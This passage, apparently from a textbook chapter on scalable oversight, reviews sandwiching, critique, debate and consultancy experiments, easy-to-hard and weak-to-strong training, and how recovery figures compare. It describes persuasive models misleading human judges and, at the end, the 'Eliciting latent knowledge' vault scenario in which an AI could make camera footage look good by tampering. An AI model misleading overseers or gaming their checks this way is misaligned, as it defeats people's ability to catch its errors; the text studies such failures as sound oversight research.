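The same arithmetic shows that the MMLU score doesn't require any ability to catch the model's errors. People who scored 57.2% with four options would know about 43% of the answers, and copying a model that gets 57.2% of the rest right would bring them to 75.6%, close to the 75.4% they actually scored. On QuALITY, the same strategy would give 72%, below the observed 76.8%. These estimates are rough, and participants probably shared some knowledge with the model, which would lower them.

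Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Confirmation bias* by analyzing the conversations from the original experiment. On MMLU, participants who ended up with the right answer took 4.5 turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. The difference was larger in a replication (3.6 and 5.8), but there was no such pattern on QuALITY. The MMLU results fit the idea that many of the correct answers came from people who already knew them or quickly accepted what the model said. They don't mean that questioning the model did harm, since people presumably talk longer about harder questions.

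This strategy's advantage over always copying the model is *k*(1 − *m*), or three points in the running example. The advantage shrinks as the model improves, and it disappears once the people know nothing that the model doesn't. We therefore can't expect a sandwiching result that depends on this advantage to carry over to superhuman systems.

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on topics that participants were expected to know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants scored 55% on their own and 71% after talking to the model for as long as they liked. This was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

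This outcome is common when people work with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, which is the case sandwiching is about, and better than either alone when the people were better than the AI.

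The model's score without human help also depends on how researchers prompt it. On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues' model went from 57.2% to 65.6% when it saw five worked examples and wrote out its reasoning 20 times, with a reward model choosing the best attempt. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate how each participant had questioned it. The most successful imitation scored 84.9% on questions where the model usually scored 75%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, which gave the model more chances to reconsider. Current models already reason at length before they answer, without a person prompting them to. Before crediting people with an improvement over the model alone, researchers should let the model reason by itself for as long as the conversation lasted.

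The experiment also needs enough questions. If the scores of 78% and 70% come from 100 proofs, the standard error of their difference is about six points, so the eight-point gap could be due to luck rather than oversight. With 400 proofs, the standard error falls to about three points.

### Critiques

The simplest way to use a model to check its own work is to talk with it. Another is to have it write critiques, or comments that point out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list the flaws in summaries of texts. Half the time, these people also saw eight critiques by a model that OpenAI had trained on critiques written by the same pool of workers.

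People in such an experiment may accept bad critiques as readily as good ones. To address this, Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. People with the model's critiques found 45% of the planted flaws, and people without them found 27%. The summary writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques and 73% of the unassisted ones valid, so people with the model's critiques didn't find more flaws just by criticizing indiscriminately.

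Planting flaws works for proofs too. A specialist can remove a necessary condition from one step of a correct proof and note where the error is. The researchers then know what the overseers should find, even if the specialist would have missed the same error in someone else's proof.

Less encouragingly, Saunders and colleagues found that a model's yes-or-no judgements of whether each summary contained a flaw were more useful for choosing the best of several summaries than its written critiques were. This suggests that the model could detect some flaws it didn't explain. Larger models wrote better critiques but showed no clear sign of closing this gap.

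### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a human judge chooses between them. Supporters of debate expect a lie to be harder to defend than to refute, so the truthful side should have an advantage even when the judge couldn't find the answer unaided. The first experiments used human debaters because models were not yet good enough to debate.

The early results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a long text write one argument for the correct answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate when they saw the arguments. The team then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), but this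 made no difference either.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result with a longer exchange. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could read a story from the hardest part of QuALITY and support their claims with quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges saw only the arguments and quotations, asked questions, and chose when to stop. For comparison, other sessions used consultancy, in which a judge talks to a single expert assigned to argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong answer in the rest.

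Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Michael and colleagues estimate that flaws in the questions limit accuracy to about 92.5% for anyone, so the judges of debates came fairly close to that limit. They were still overconfident in the debates where they reported at least 95% confidence, and were right in 88% of them. The comparison between debate and consultancy is somewhat loose, because the team didn't add consultancy until a few months into the experiment and the group of debaters changed over time.

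These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest, because the experiments differed. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who saw arguments with judges who didn't, and neither group could question anyone. Michael and colleagues let their judges ask questions, and their baseline was an adviser who lied half the time.

That adviser limits how well the experiment tests supervision. When GPT-4 replaced the experts, the difference between debate and consultancy disappeared, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges in 40% of cases. Debate may regain its advantage with more persuasive models. According to Recchia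 and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In practice, a developer would ask the model for the answer it considers right, rather than assign it one at random. Researchers call this open consultancy, and it is much harder to beat than assigned consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker models as judges and found that debate beat assigned consultancy on every task they tried. But debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy, as Recchia and colleagues note. Judges did better with debate than with open consultancy when the stronger model was wrong, and worse when it was right.

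Simple arithmetic explains how the two comparisons can disagree. If the model is right with probability *m*, and the judge is right with probability *r* when the model is right and *w* when it is wrong, the judge's overall accuracy is

*mr* + (1 − *m*)*w*

Suppose debate raises *w* by ten points and lowers *r* by four. With an assigned consultant, *m* is 0.5, so accuracy rises by three points. With a model that is right three times out of four, accuracy falls by half a point. Researchers should therefore report *r* and *w* separately. If the errors are dangerous, catching them may be worth a small loss of average accuracy, and readers can't judge this from the average alone.

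Recchia and colleagues' first experiment shows the same contrast with human judges. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They did better than the others on questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. Overall, they scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the planned tests found no significant benefit.

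A second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 of the model's answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half the freelancers also received a list of points to check, written by the model (GPT-4 this time). They scored 73% with the list and 74% without it, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time. Research even increased people's confidence in the model's wrong answers, perhaps because they found support for some of its claims and took this as evidence for its conclusion. A separate group of ten people who never saw the model's answers also scored 73%. Web access had brought the non-experts almost level with the model, which is a reason for the original rule against material written by experts. As of July 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and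 a current frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

### Gaps in information and gaps in skill

Non-experts can be weak in different ways, and a method that helps with one weakness may not help with another. In the debates about stories, the judges could have understood the text but weren't allowed to see it. In the questions about surgery or Lojban, they could see everything but didn't know enough to evaluate it.

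| Experiment | What the overseers lacked | What they could check claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Subject knowledge | The model's consistency |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Time to read the story | The story, by searching it |
| Saunders and colleagues | Time and attention | The full text |
| Michael and colleagues | Access to the story | Quotations marked as genuine |
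| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | Subject knowledge | The model's consistency |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Subject knowledge | The web |

Most of the clear successes come from the rows where people could compare what they were told with a text they understood. Participants on timed QuALITY, for example, asked the model for quotations and then searched the story for them. On MMLU, they could only ask the same thing in several ways and watch for contradictions, which would fail against a model that was consistently wrong. (The negative results of Parrish and colleagues show that a text alone doesn't guarantee success.)

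In the running example, the judge could lack either information or skill. To create a gap in information, the researchers could hide a long proof from a competent mathematician and let two debaters quote from it. If one debater claimed that the proof never shows a certain function to be continuous, the other could quote the line that does. To create a gap in skill, the researchers could show the whole proof to someone with modest training. The debaters might then disagree about whether continuity is enough for the next step, and no quotation would settle this for a judge who doesn't know the relevant theorem. The debaters could try to break the disagreement into smaller steps, and the experiment would test whether they can make those steps simple enough for the judge to decide.

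A superhuman model would probably create both gaps at once, since it could draw on more material than anyone can read and reason about it in ways that people find hard to follow. Michael and colleagues say that their experiment covers only a limited notion of expertise and that the result may not extend to differences in reasoning skill. Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, but used models as judges.

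### Artificial sandwiching

Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which used weaker models as judges, is an example of artificial sandwiching. To run this kind of experiment on proofs, researchers choose a small model that does poorly on the task and a larger one that does better. They have the small model question the larger one or judge a debate between two copies of it, then compare the small model's verdicts with the answer key. The small model must be good enough to follow the method, since researchers learn little about debate from a judge that can't keep track of one. They can also create the gap in ability by restricting the judge, for instance by giving it only enough working memory for a few pages of a long proof.

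Like weak-to-strong experiments, this setup uses a weak model as the supervisor. But here the supervisor can use the stronger model's help to reach a better judgement, and the experiment requires no training.

Researchers sometimes use models in place of human participants because it is faster. An experiment with people usually takes weeks to set up, while a new version with models can run in hours. Researchers can try 50 ways of organising a debate on models, then test the best three with people.

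Experiments that use models in place of human overseers don't capture the way paid participants get bored, hurry to finish or misread instructions, and they can't test an interface or a training session designed for people. Researchers also have to give the strong model a reason to mislead, or the weak model can copy its answers. The information gap between the models may be smaller than it looks. Michael and colleagues warn that their stories are in the public domain and are likely to appear in models' training data, so an AI judge might have memorized a story that it isn't supposed to have access to.

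Replacing the human user with a small model also loses something when the task depends on what a particular person wants. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies users without software expertise who want a model to produce something they can't fully specify or check. Part of the problem is conveying what the user intends. Experts take no part in the process, but afterwards they judge how closely the output matches that intention. A small model can play the user if researchers give it a written goal, but then someone has already done the hard work of writing the goal down.

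### When experts no longer outrank the model

Every version of the design needs people who are clearly better than the model, and they are becoming hard to find. In their 2022 experiment, Bowman and colleagues estimated that experts were more than 20 points ahead of the model on both tests. By 2025, GPT-5 could grade proofs as well as the human judges of the Open Proof Corpus.

The latest round of First Proof, in which the best system passed nine of the ten problems, suggests that research-level mathematics is going the same way. But specialists may keep their advantage in checking proofs for longer, because finding an error in someone else's proof is a separate skill from writing one.

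The experiment becomes impractical well before the margin between the model and the specialists disappears. Suppose the model in the running example improves from 70% to 90% while the specialists stay at 92%. If the specialists' score is the limit, even a perfect method could improve on the model by only about two points. The researchers would need roughly 1,800 proofs to detect a difference that small, and errors in the specialists' verdicts could easily be larger than the difference.

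One workaround is to use an older or smaller model, which restores the margin. The experiment can still test whether people can oversee a model that outperforms them. But the results are weaker evidence about current models, which may be more persuasive and make errors that are harder to spot.

Another approach is to collect solutions whose errors experts have already identified. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of law, surgery and Lojban. The mathematics dataset has 190 solutions divided into steps, some correct and some flawed. Experts wrote the flawed solutions for some of the science questions and marked individual sentences in the mixed dataset. The researchers score overseers on whether they recognise that a solution is flawed and whether they identify the same error as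 the expert.

The second score matters because a judge can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. If the error is in step 4 and a debater persuades the judge that step 9 is wrong, a yes-or-no test will count the verdict as correct. A method that works this way rewards persuasive objections, and there is no reason to expect it to keep working on harder proofs. The programming dataset includes arguments like this, which reach the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentify what is wrong with it.

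Recchia and colleagues also measured how well various models find the errors, so that researchers can pick a weak model as the judge and a strong one as the system to oversee. The models they tested, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using the datasets now would have to repeat the measurements on current models. Planted errors will stay useful longer than ordinary expert verdicts, because whoever plants an error knows where it is however good the model becomes. But they may be easier to find than the errors models make on their own.

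Specialists can also share the work. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses complementary labels, which rule out one wrong answer without giving the right one, for questions too broad for any single expert. Suppose a flawed proof has four parts from different fields of mathematics and the model has to identify which part contains the error. A topologist who can't assess the whole proof may still be able to confirm that the topological part is sound, which rules out one of the four answers.

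If specialists rule out one of the *K* − 1 wrong options at random, a model with accuracy *a* will choose the option they ruled out with probability *q* = (1 − *a*)/(*K* − 1). The researchers can observe *q* and work backwards:

*a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*q*

If there are four parts and a model picks the cleared one 10% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 70%, even though nobody has located any of the errors. The estimate is noisier than one from full answers, and here it needs nearly four times as many labels to reach the same precision. It also assumes that the specialists are right about their own parts and that each error lies within a single part, since they could all miss an error in how the parts fit together.

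## Running an easy-to-hard experiment

In an easy-to-hard experiment, the student learns only from correct labels on easy problems and gets no supervision on hard ones. The experiment needs no human participants, so it costs about as much as a weak-to-strong one. The main difficulty is deciding which problems count as hard.

### The procedure

With school-level proofs as the easy problems and advanced proofs as the hard ones, the running example goes as follows.

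1. Choose a measure of difficulty and use it to pick out an easy set and a hard set. Leaving out the middle of the range keeps the two sets clearly apart.
2. Check that the untuned model does worse on the hard proofs. If it doesn't, the measure isn't tracking anything the model finds hard.
3. Train the model on easy proofs with correct verdicts. This is the student.
4. Train a fresh copy on the same number of hard proofs, again with correct verdicts. Its score is the ceiling.
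5. Score the untuned model, the student and the ceiling model on hard proofs that appear in neither training set.

The researchers need correct verdicts on hard proofs for steps 4 and 5, and these are scarce. One experiment had only 603 college-level questions for training and testing, so each model trained on 160. To decide when to stop training the student, the researchers can use held-out easy proofs but, as in weak-to-strong experiments, shouldn't use the verdicts on hard proofs.

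It also helps to train another copy of the model on trivial questions in the same format. If that copy does as well as the student, the student may have learned only how to present its answers.

### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The easy problems stand for those that people can label correctly, so a measure of difficulty based on human ability best matches the real situation. But whether training transfers to the hard problems may depend on which problems are hard for the model, and these can be quite different from the ones that are hard for people.

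| Measure | Where it comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| School grade or course level | The exam or textbook that contains the question | Coarse, since questions within one grade vary a lot |
| Expert rating | Specialists who read each question | Slow, and a model may struggle with what experts find easy |
| Length or number of steps | The question or a worked solution | Longer questions sometimes include helpful context |
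| Puzzle rating | The success rate of human players | Exists in few fields |
| Smallest model that succeeds | Tests of models of several sizes | May not match what people find hard |
| The student's own success rate | Repeated attempts by the student | Changes as the student learns |

Chess puzzles are rated like chess players. The chess site Lichess treats each attempt as a game between the player and the puzzle, and adjusts both ratings according to the result. Under the standard formula, a player rated 1500 has about a 5% chance of solving a puzzle rated 2000.

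To measure difficulty by model size, Burns and colleagues trained models of several sizes on correct labels and recorded which held-out questions each one answered correctly. A question's difficulty is the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, gets it right. If only the second-smallest of four models gets a question wrong, its difficulty is the size of the third, even though the smallest model also got it right.

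Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, instead estimated difficulty from the published results of thousands of models. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which assumes that a test-taker of ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *β*)))

Fitting this formula to all the results at once gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score. Puzzle ratings work in much the same way, but with people instead of models.

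The resulting difficulty scores were only loosely related to human measures of difficulty. The highest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but −0.08 on MATH.

Human measures of difficulty also differ from one another. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared six of them and one model-based measure, and found fairly low correlations. But their main model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on almost every measure. Both can be true because a measure can track average accuracy while ranking individual questions poorly.

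Asking a model to rate difficulty doesn't reliably solve this. Burns and colleagues had GPT-4 judge which of two questions was easier. Its rankings matched the human-assigned levels on MATH but were less consistent with other difficulty measures on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context could make them easier for small models.

A student can therefore do well on "hard" problems that are easy for it. An advanced proof may be easy for a model to check if the error is a slip in algebra, and a school-level proof may be difficult to check if it relies on a diagram. Researchers can guard against this by reporting results under at least one human measure of difficulty and one model-based measure.

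### Easy chess puzzles and hard ones

Burns and colleagues got a clear negative result in chess. They trained models on the correct first moves of easy Lichess puzzles, capping the puzzle rating at several levels from 800 to 1300. They used 50,000 puzzles to train each model, except at the lowest cap, where only 25,000 were used because there weren't enough puzzles. They then tested the models on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or more.

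Training improved accuracy on the full test set, and the improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. On puzzles rated 2000 or more, however, the trained models did no better than the untuned ones, and sometimes did slightly worse. The average alone would not have shown this. One complication is that a puzzle's rating reflects the whole sequence of moves, while the models only had to find the first.

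On language tasks, the researchers sorted questions by the smallest model that could answer them, then trained models on equal numbers of questions up to various difficulty limits. Raising the limit generally improved accuracy, so leaving out hard examples hurt performance even though every label was correct. Large models still often did well after training on easy questions alone. Small models got worse once the training questions were too hard for them.

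Results were better when GPT-4's rankings defined difficulty. Burns and colleagues point out that noise in those rankings may have helped, presumably because it put some hard questions in the easy set.

### Measuring how much of the gap easy data recovers

Hase and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in January 2024, a month after the chess result. They measured success by the supervision gap recovered (SGR), with all scores taken on hard test questions:

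SGR = (student − untuned) / (ceiling − untuned)

An SGR of 1 means that training on easy questions helped as much as training on hard ones, and 0 means that it didn't help at all. Suppose the untuned model in the running example judges 70% of the advanced proofs correctly, the student trained on easy proofs 80%, and the copy trained on hard proofs 84%. Training on easy proofs gained 10 percentage points and training on hard proofs gained 14, so the SGR is 10/14, or about 0.71.

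Their main model was Llama 2 70B, which they taught mostly by putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt. The table shows their results for four datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Easy examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | Grades 3 to 5 | Grade 8 | 0.96 ± 0.10 |
| MMLU (five science subjects) | High school | College | 0.97 ± 0.59 |
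| GSM8K (word problems) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 1 or 2 steps | 4 or 5 steps | 0.72 ± 0.93 |

Hase and colleagues summarise these results as a recovery of 70% to 100%, but only the ARC figure is precise. The StrategyQA interval includes zero. As with PGR, a small denominator makes the ratio imprecise. On the MMLU questions as a whole, for instance, solved examples of mixed difficulty raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 56.8%, which makes it hard to tell good examples from bad ones. In the running example, the SGR of 0.71 would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the test used 600 advanced proofs and the three scores' errors were independent.

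The choice of untuned score also matters, because a low one makes easy training look better. On GSM8K, Llama 2 solved 4.8% of problems without examples and 56.2% with eight. Some of that jump probably came from seeing how to lay out the reasoning and state the answer, which examples of any difficulty could teach. Hase and colleagues checked for this on MMLU and StrategyQA by using trivial examples in the right format. They found that the difficulty of the examples still mattered, so format wasn't the whole explanation, at least on those datasets.

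Hase and colleagues think the examples mainly elicit what the model already knows, which is plausible because ten school questions can't teach a model college physics. If so, the result depends on what the model learned in pretraining, which may have included the test questions. Recovery also fell as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college science questions, SGR was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones.

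Easy data also has practical advantages. Hase and colleagues found that if hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending a fixed budget on easy questions was more often than not the better choice. Easy data also gave better results on MMLU when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. In the running example, the researchers might do better with 200 verdicts on school-level proofs than with 100 on advanced ones, even if they could afford specialists to judge the advanced proofs.

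### Using a reward model trained on easy problems

Models often find it easier to evaluate a solution than to write one, so an evaluator might generalize better to harder problems than a generator. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this idea in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) on MATH, which sorts its problems into five difficulty levels. They treated levels 1 to 3 as easy and withheld the answers to levels 4 and 5. The method has three steps.

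1. Fine-tune a model, the generator, on solutions to easy problems.
2. Train a reward model on easy problems to score solutions, usually one step at a time.
3. Let the generator attempt hard problems, and use the reward model's scores to choose among its attempts or to train it further by reinforcement learning.

In the running example, the proof judge would be the reward model. After learning from school-level proofs, it would guide a second model that writes advanced ones.

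Sun and colleagues preferred weighted voting for re-ranking, or choosing among attempts. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer. Suppose three attempts give 12, with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and two give 15, with scores of 0.7 and 0.8. A majority vote would choose 12, but weighted voting chooses 15 because its total score is 1.5, compared with 0.7 for 12.

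With weighted voting over 1,024 attempts per problem, a 34-billion-parameter generator reached 52.5% on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems. Simple majority voting over 256 attempts reached at most 46.0%. Weighted voting had a larger advantage on the harder problems, which supports the idea that evaluation transfers better than generation. Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They used a reward model trained on introductory exercises to choose one of 16 attempts by a 34-billion-parameter model at each interview-level problem. Of the chosen attempts, 10.7% were fully correct, compared with 6.0% for a single attempt.

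The reinforcement learning result is less convincing. A seven-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on MATH500, slightly above the 33.0% of an earlier model trained on all difficulty levels, but most of the improvement came from the easy problems in MATH500. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models of this size. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO is direct preference optimization, described earlier.

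| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Then PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Then DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

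Judging from the scores, about 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% is three problems. DPO did just as well without the hard problems and much worse with them. In a second series, which used step-by-step labels made by people, the score on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, or seven problems. None of this is strong evidence that the generator learned to solve harder problems from the reward model. The researchers also chose the best version of each model by its accuracy on validation problems from all five levels, so the answers to some hard problems did influence the results.

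Sun and colleagues chose not to report a recovery measure because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on everything. In the second series, PPO on easy problems raised the hard score from 12.2% to 14.1%, while PPO on hard problems lowered it to 9.2%. Taking 12.2% as the starting point and 9.2% as the ceiling would give a recovery of 1.9/(−3.0), or about −0.63. The result is negative even though the student improved, because training on hard problems put the ceiling below the starting point.

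### What later work confirms and limits

The models used in all three studies are now outdated. Competition problems like those in MATH are no longer hard for systems that can pass most of First Proof's research problems. Whether training on easy problems transfers to hard ones is still an open question, and results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it depends on how much harder the hard problems are and on the training method.

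Kordi and colleagues did the most detailed test of how the gap in difficulty between training and test data affects transfer. They sorted each of six datasets into ten equal bins using their model-based measure of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one bin at a time and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring bins and weakened as the gap grew, sometimes leaving the model worse than before training. Neither easy nor hard training data helped consistently across the range. The pattern was broadly the same for seven models with up to 14 billion parameters.

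Two differences between the experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict Hase and colleagues. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, so there was probably less left to elicit. They also defined difficulty by how hard questions are for models. When people choose the easy questions instead, some will be hard for the model, and training on those may help with other hard questions.

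If so, Hase and colleagues' setup better matches the practical question of what people can achieve with the labels they can provide. Kordi and colleagues' setup shows how far the training itself generalizes to harder problems. Their result should worry anyone who hopes to supervise a model on problems that are much harder, for people and models alike, than anything in its training data.

Kordi and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but developers train today's reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small graph problems, with at most 14 nodes and edges in total, improved on larger ones under every method except plain fine-tuning. The largest gains came from GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. But training barely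 helped, or even hurt, when the same procedures appeared in a different representation. A proof judge might similarly handle longer proofs of a familiar kind but fail on an unfamiliar style of argument.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison with hard training. GRPO learns from differences between attempts, so a problem teaches nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attempts include both a success and a failure is

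1 − *p*^*n* − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With eight attempts, this probability is over 99% when *p* is one half, about 8% when *p* is 0.99, and 0.8% when *p* is 0.001. Problems can therefore be too easy or too hard to be useful. This may explain why Pikus and colleagues (2025), whom Kordi and colleagues cite, got the best results from GRPO by training on the hardest examples. The model must have been able to solve those examples at least some of the time.

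*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines hard problems as those on which the model's success rate over *k* attempts is close to zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on them, and penalising wrong answers can make the model worse. A ceiling model trained this way may barely improve on the untuned model. SGR would then be very large, negative or undefined, as it would have been for Sun and colleagues.

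One remedy is to rewrite the hard problems in simpler forms. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) does this and adjusts the mix as the model learns. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. The method relies on known answers to hard problems, so it can't replace easy-to-hard supervision. But it could help researchers train a fairer ceiling model.

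In the running example, a guess between "sound" and "flawed" is right about half the time on a balanced set, so missing rewards aren't a problem. The danger is that training will reward lucky guesses along with good reasoning. Researchers could reduce this danger by also asking the model to locate the error.

Distillation doesn't require successful attempts, because the teacher gives feedback on every word. Yet in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students trained only on grade-school problems or only on extremely hard ones generally did worse than those trained on a broad mixture. A range of difficulties therefore seems safer when developers have the choice, but the supervision problem is that they may not have labels for the hardest problems.

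### How this differs from weak-to-strong

Easy-to-hard experiments change the questions between training and test, which statisticians call covariate shift, whereas weak-to-strong experiments keep the same kind of question but train the model on labels, some of which are wrong. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear which setup will prove more relevant to superhuman models.

People supervising a superhuman model may have reliable labels for simple tasks, unreliable labels for harder ones and none for the hardest, which combines the problems in weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard experiments. The two setups also overlap more than their definitions suggest, because weak supervisors tend to be right about easy questions and wrong about hard ones.

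Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, trace part of the success of weak-to-strong training to examples that contain both an easy and a hard pattern. Suppose a small model can spot division by zero but not a confusion between "for every" and "there exists". If a proof contains both errors, the small model will label it as flawed because of the division. A larger student trained on such labels can learn that the confusion is also a sign of a flawed proof, and then recognize proofs in which it is the only error.

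The researchers can't see directly which examples contain both patterns, so they estimate this in two steps. They first set aside examples on which the weak model has low confidence, since these probably contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they pick the examples whose internal representations most resemble those of the examples they set aside.

To test the explanation, Shin and colleagues varied the share of these overlapping examples in the training data, using the same two models as EleutherAI. With few overlapping examples, the student could end up worse than its supervisor. With more, it matched or slightly beat the supervisor, and with enough it approached the ceiling. In a simulation where they knew which examples contained which pattern, the improvement came mostly from examples with only the hard pattern, as the explanation predicts.

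In the experiment with language models, the method selects examples on which the supervisor is confident. These examples probably have more accurate labels, so some of the improvement may come from the more accurate labels rather than from the overlap.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) provides mathematical support under simplified conditions. Its weak model does no better than chance on examples with only the hard pattern, yet a stronger model trained on the weak model's labels can reach almost perfect accuracy if enough examples contain both the easy and the hard pattern. When data was plentiful, training for too long removed the benefit, much as Burns and colleagues' student models began to copy their supervisors' errors.

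Overlap might also explain why easy chess puzzles didn't help with hard ones. If puzzles rated below 1300 rarely contain the ideas needed at 2000, a model trained on them will learn little about those ideas, even if the labels are correct. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by adding puzzles that combine a simple tactic with a difficult one. School-level proofs may likewise never contain the kinds of error that make advanced proofs hard to judge.

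### Why recovery figures from different setups don't compare

PGR and SGR both equal 1 when the student reaches the ceiling, but PGR measures improvement over the weak supervisor's score, while SGR measures improvement over the untuned model's score. Hase and colleagues chose the untuned model as the baseline because a strong model with no training on the task can greatly outperform a weak model trained on it.

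In the earlier weak-to-strong example, the supervisor scored 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, so PGR was 15/30 = 0.5. Suppose the student's untuned version already scored 70% on the same proofs. If we measure from 70% instead of 60%, the weak labels added five of the 20 available points, and recovery falls to 5/20 = 0.25, even though the student still scores 75%.

The two measures are related by

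1 − SGR = (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − supervisor) / (ceiling − untuned)

where SGR here means recovery counted from the untuned score. They agree only if the supervisor and the untuned model score the same, or if the student reaches the ceiling. The difference can even change the sign. If the student had scored 68%, PGR would have been 0.27, although training had made the model two points worse.

The easy-to-hard figure of 0.71 and the weak-to-strong figure of 0.5 therefore don't show that easy labels are better than weak ones. Recalculating the second figure from the same kind of starting point gives 0.25, but the two still aren't comparable. The easy-to-hard test contains only advanced proofs, while the weak-to-strong test contains the same mixture as its training data, and the two ceilings (84% and 90%) come from training on different proofs.

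A fair comparison of weak and easy labels would use one model and one set of hard test proofs. The researchers would train one copy of the model on a small model's verdicts on hard proofs, another on correct verdicts on easy proofs, and a third on correct verdicts on hard proofs. If the untuned model scored 70% and the copies scored 74%, 80% and 84%, the weak labels would have recovered 0.29 of the gap between 70% and 84%, and the easy labels 0.71. Both fractions would use the same starting point, ceiling and test, so the difference between them would reflect the supervision.

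## Checking whether the supervisor errs as people would

Two equally accurate supervisors can teach a student different things. Suppose each judges 60% of proofs correctly, but one makes its mistakes at random while the other accepts any proof that looks tidy. The student can't predict the random mistakes, so the first supervisor can teach it only which proofs are flawed, whereas the second can also teach it to accept tidy ones. Human supervisors may well resemble the second, so it matters how readily a student can copy their mistakes. This is the problem of imitation saliency, introduced earlier.

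### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video in the second case, the system must in some sense take the tampering into account. Its developers therefore add a second output, the reporter, which uses the same internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

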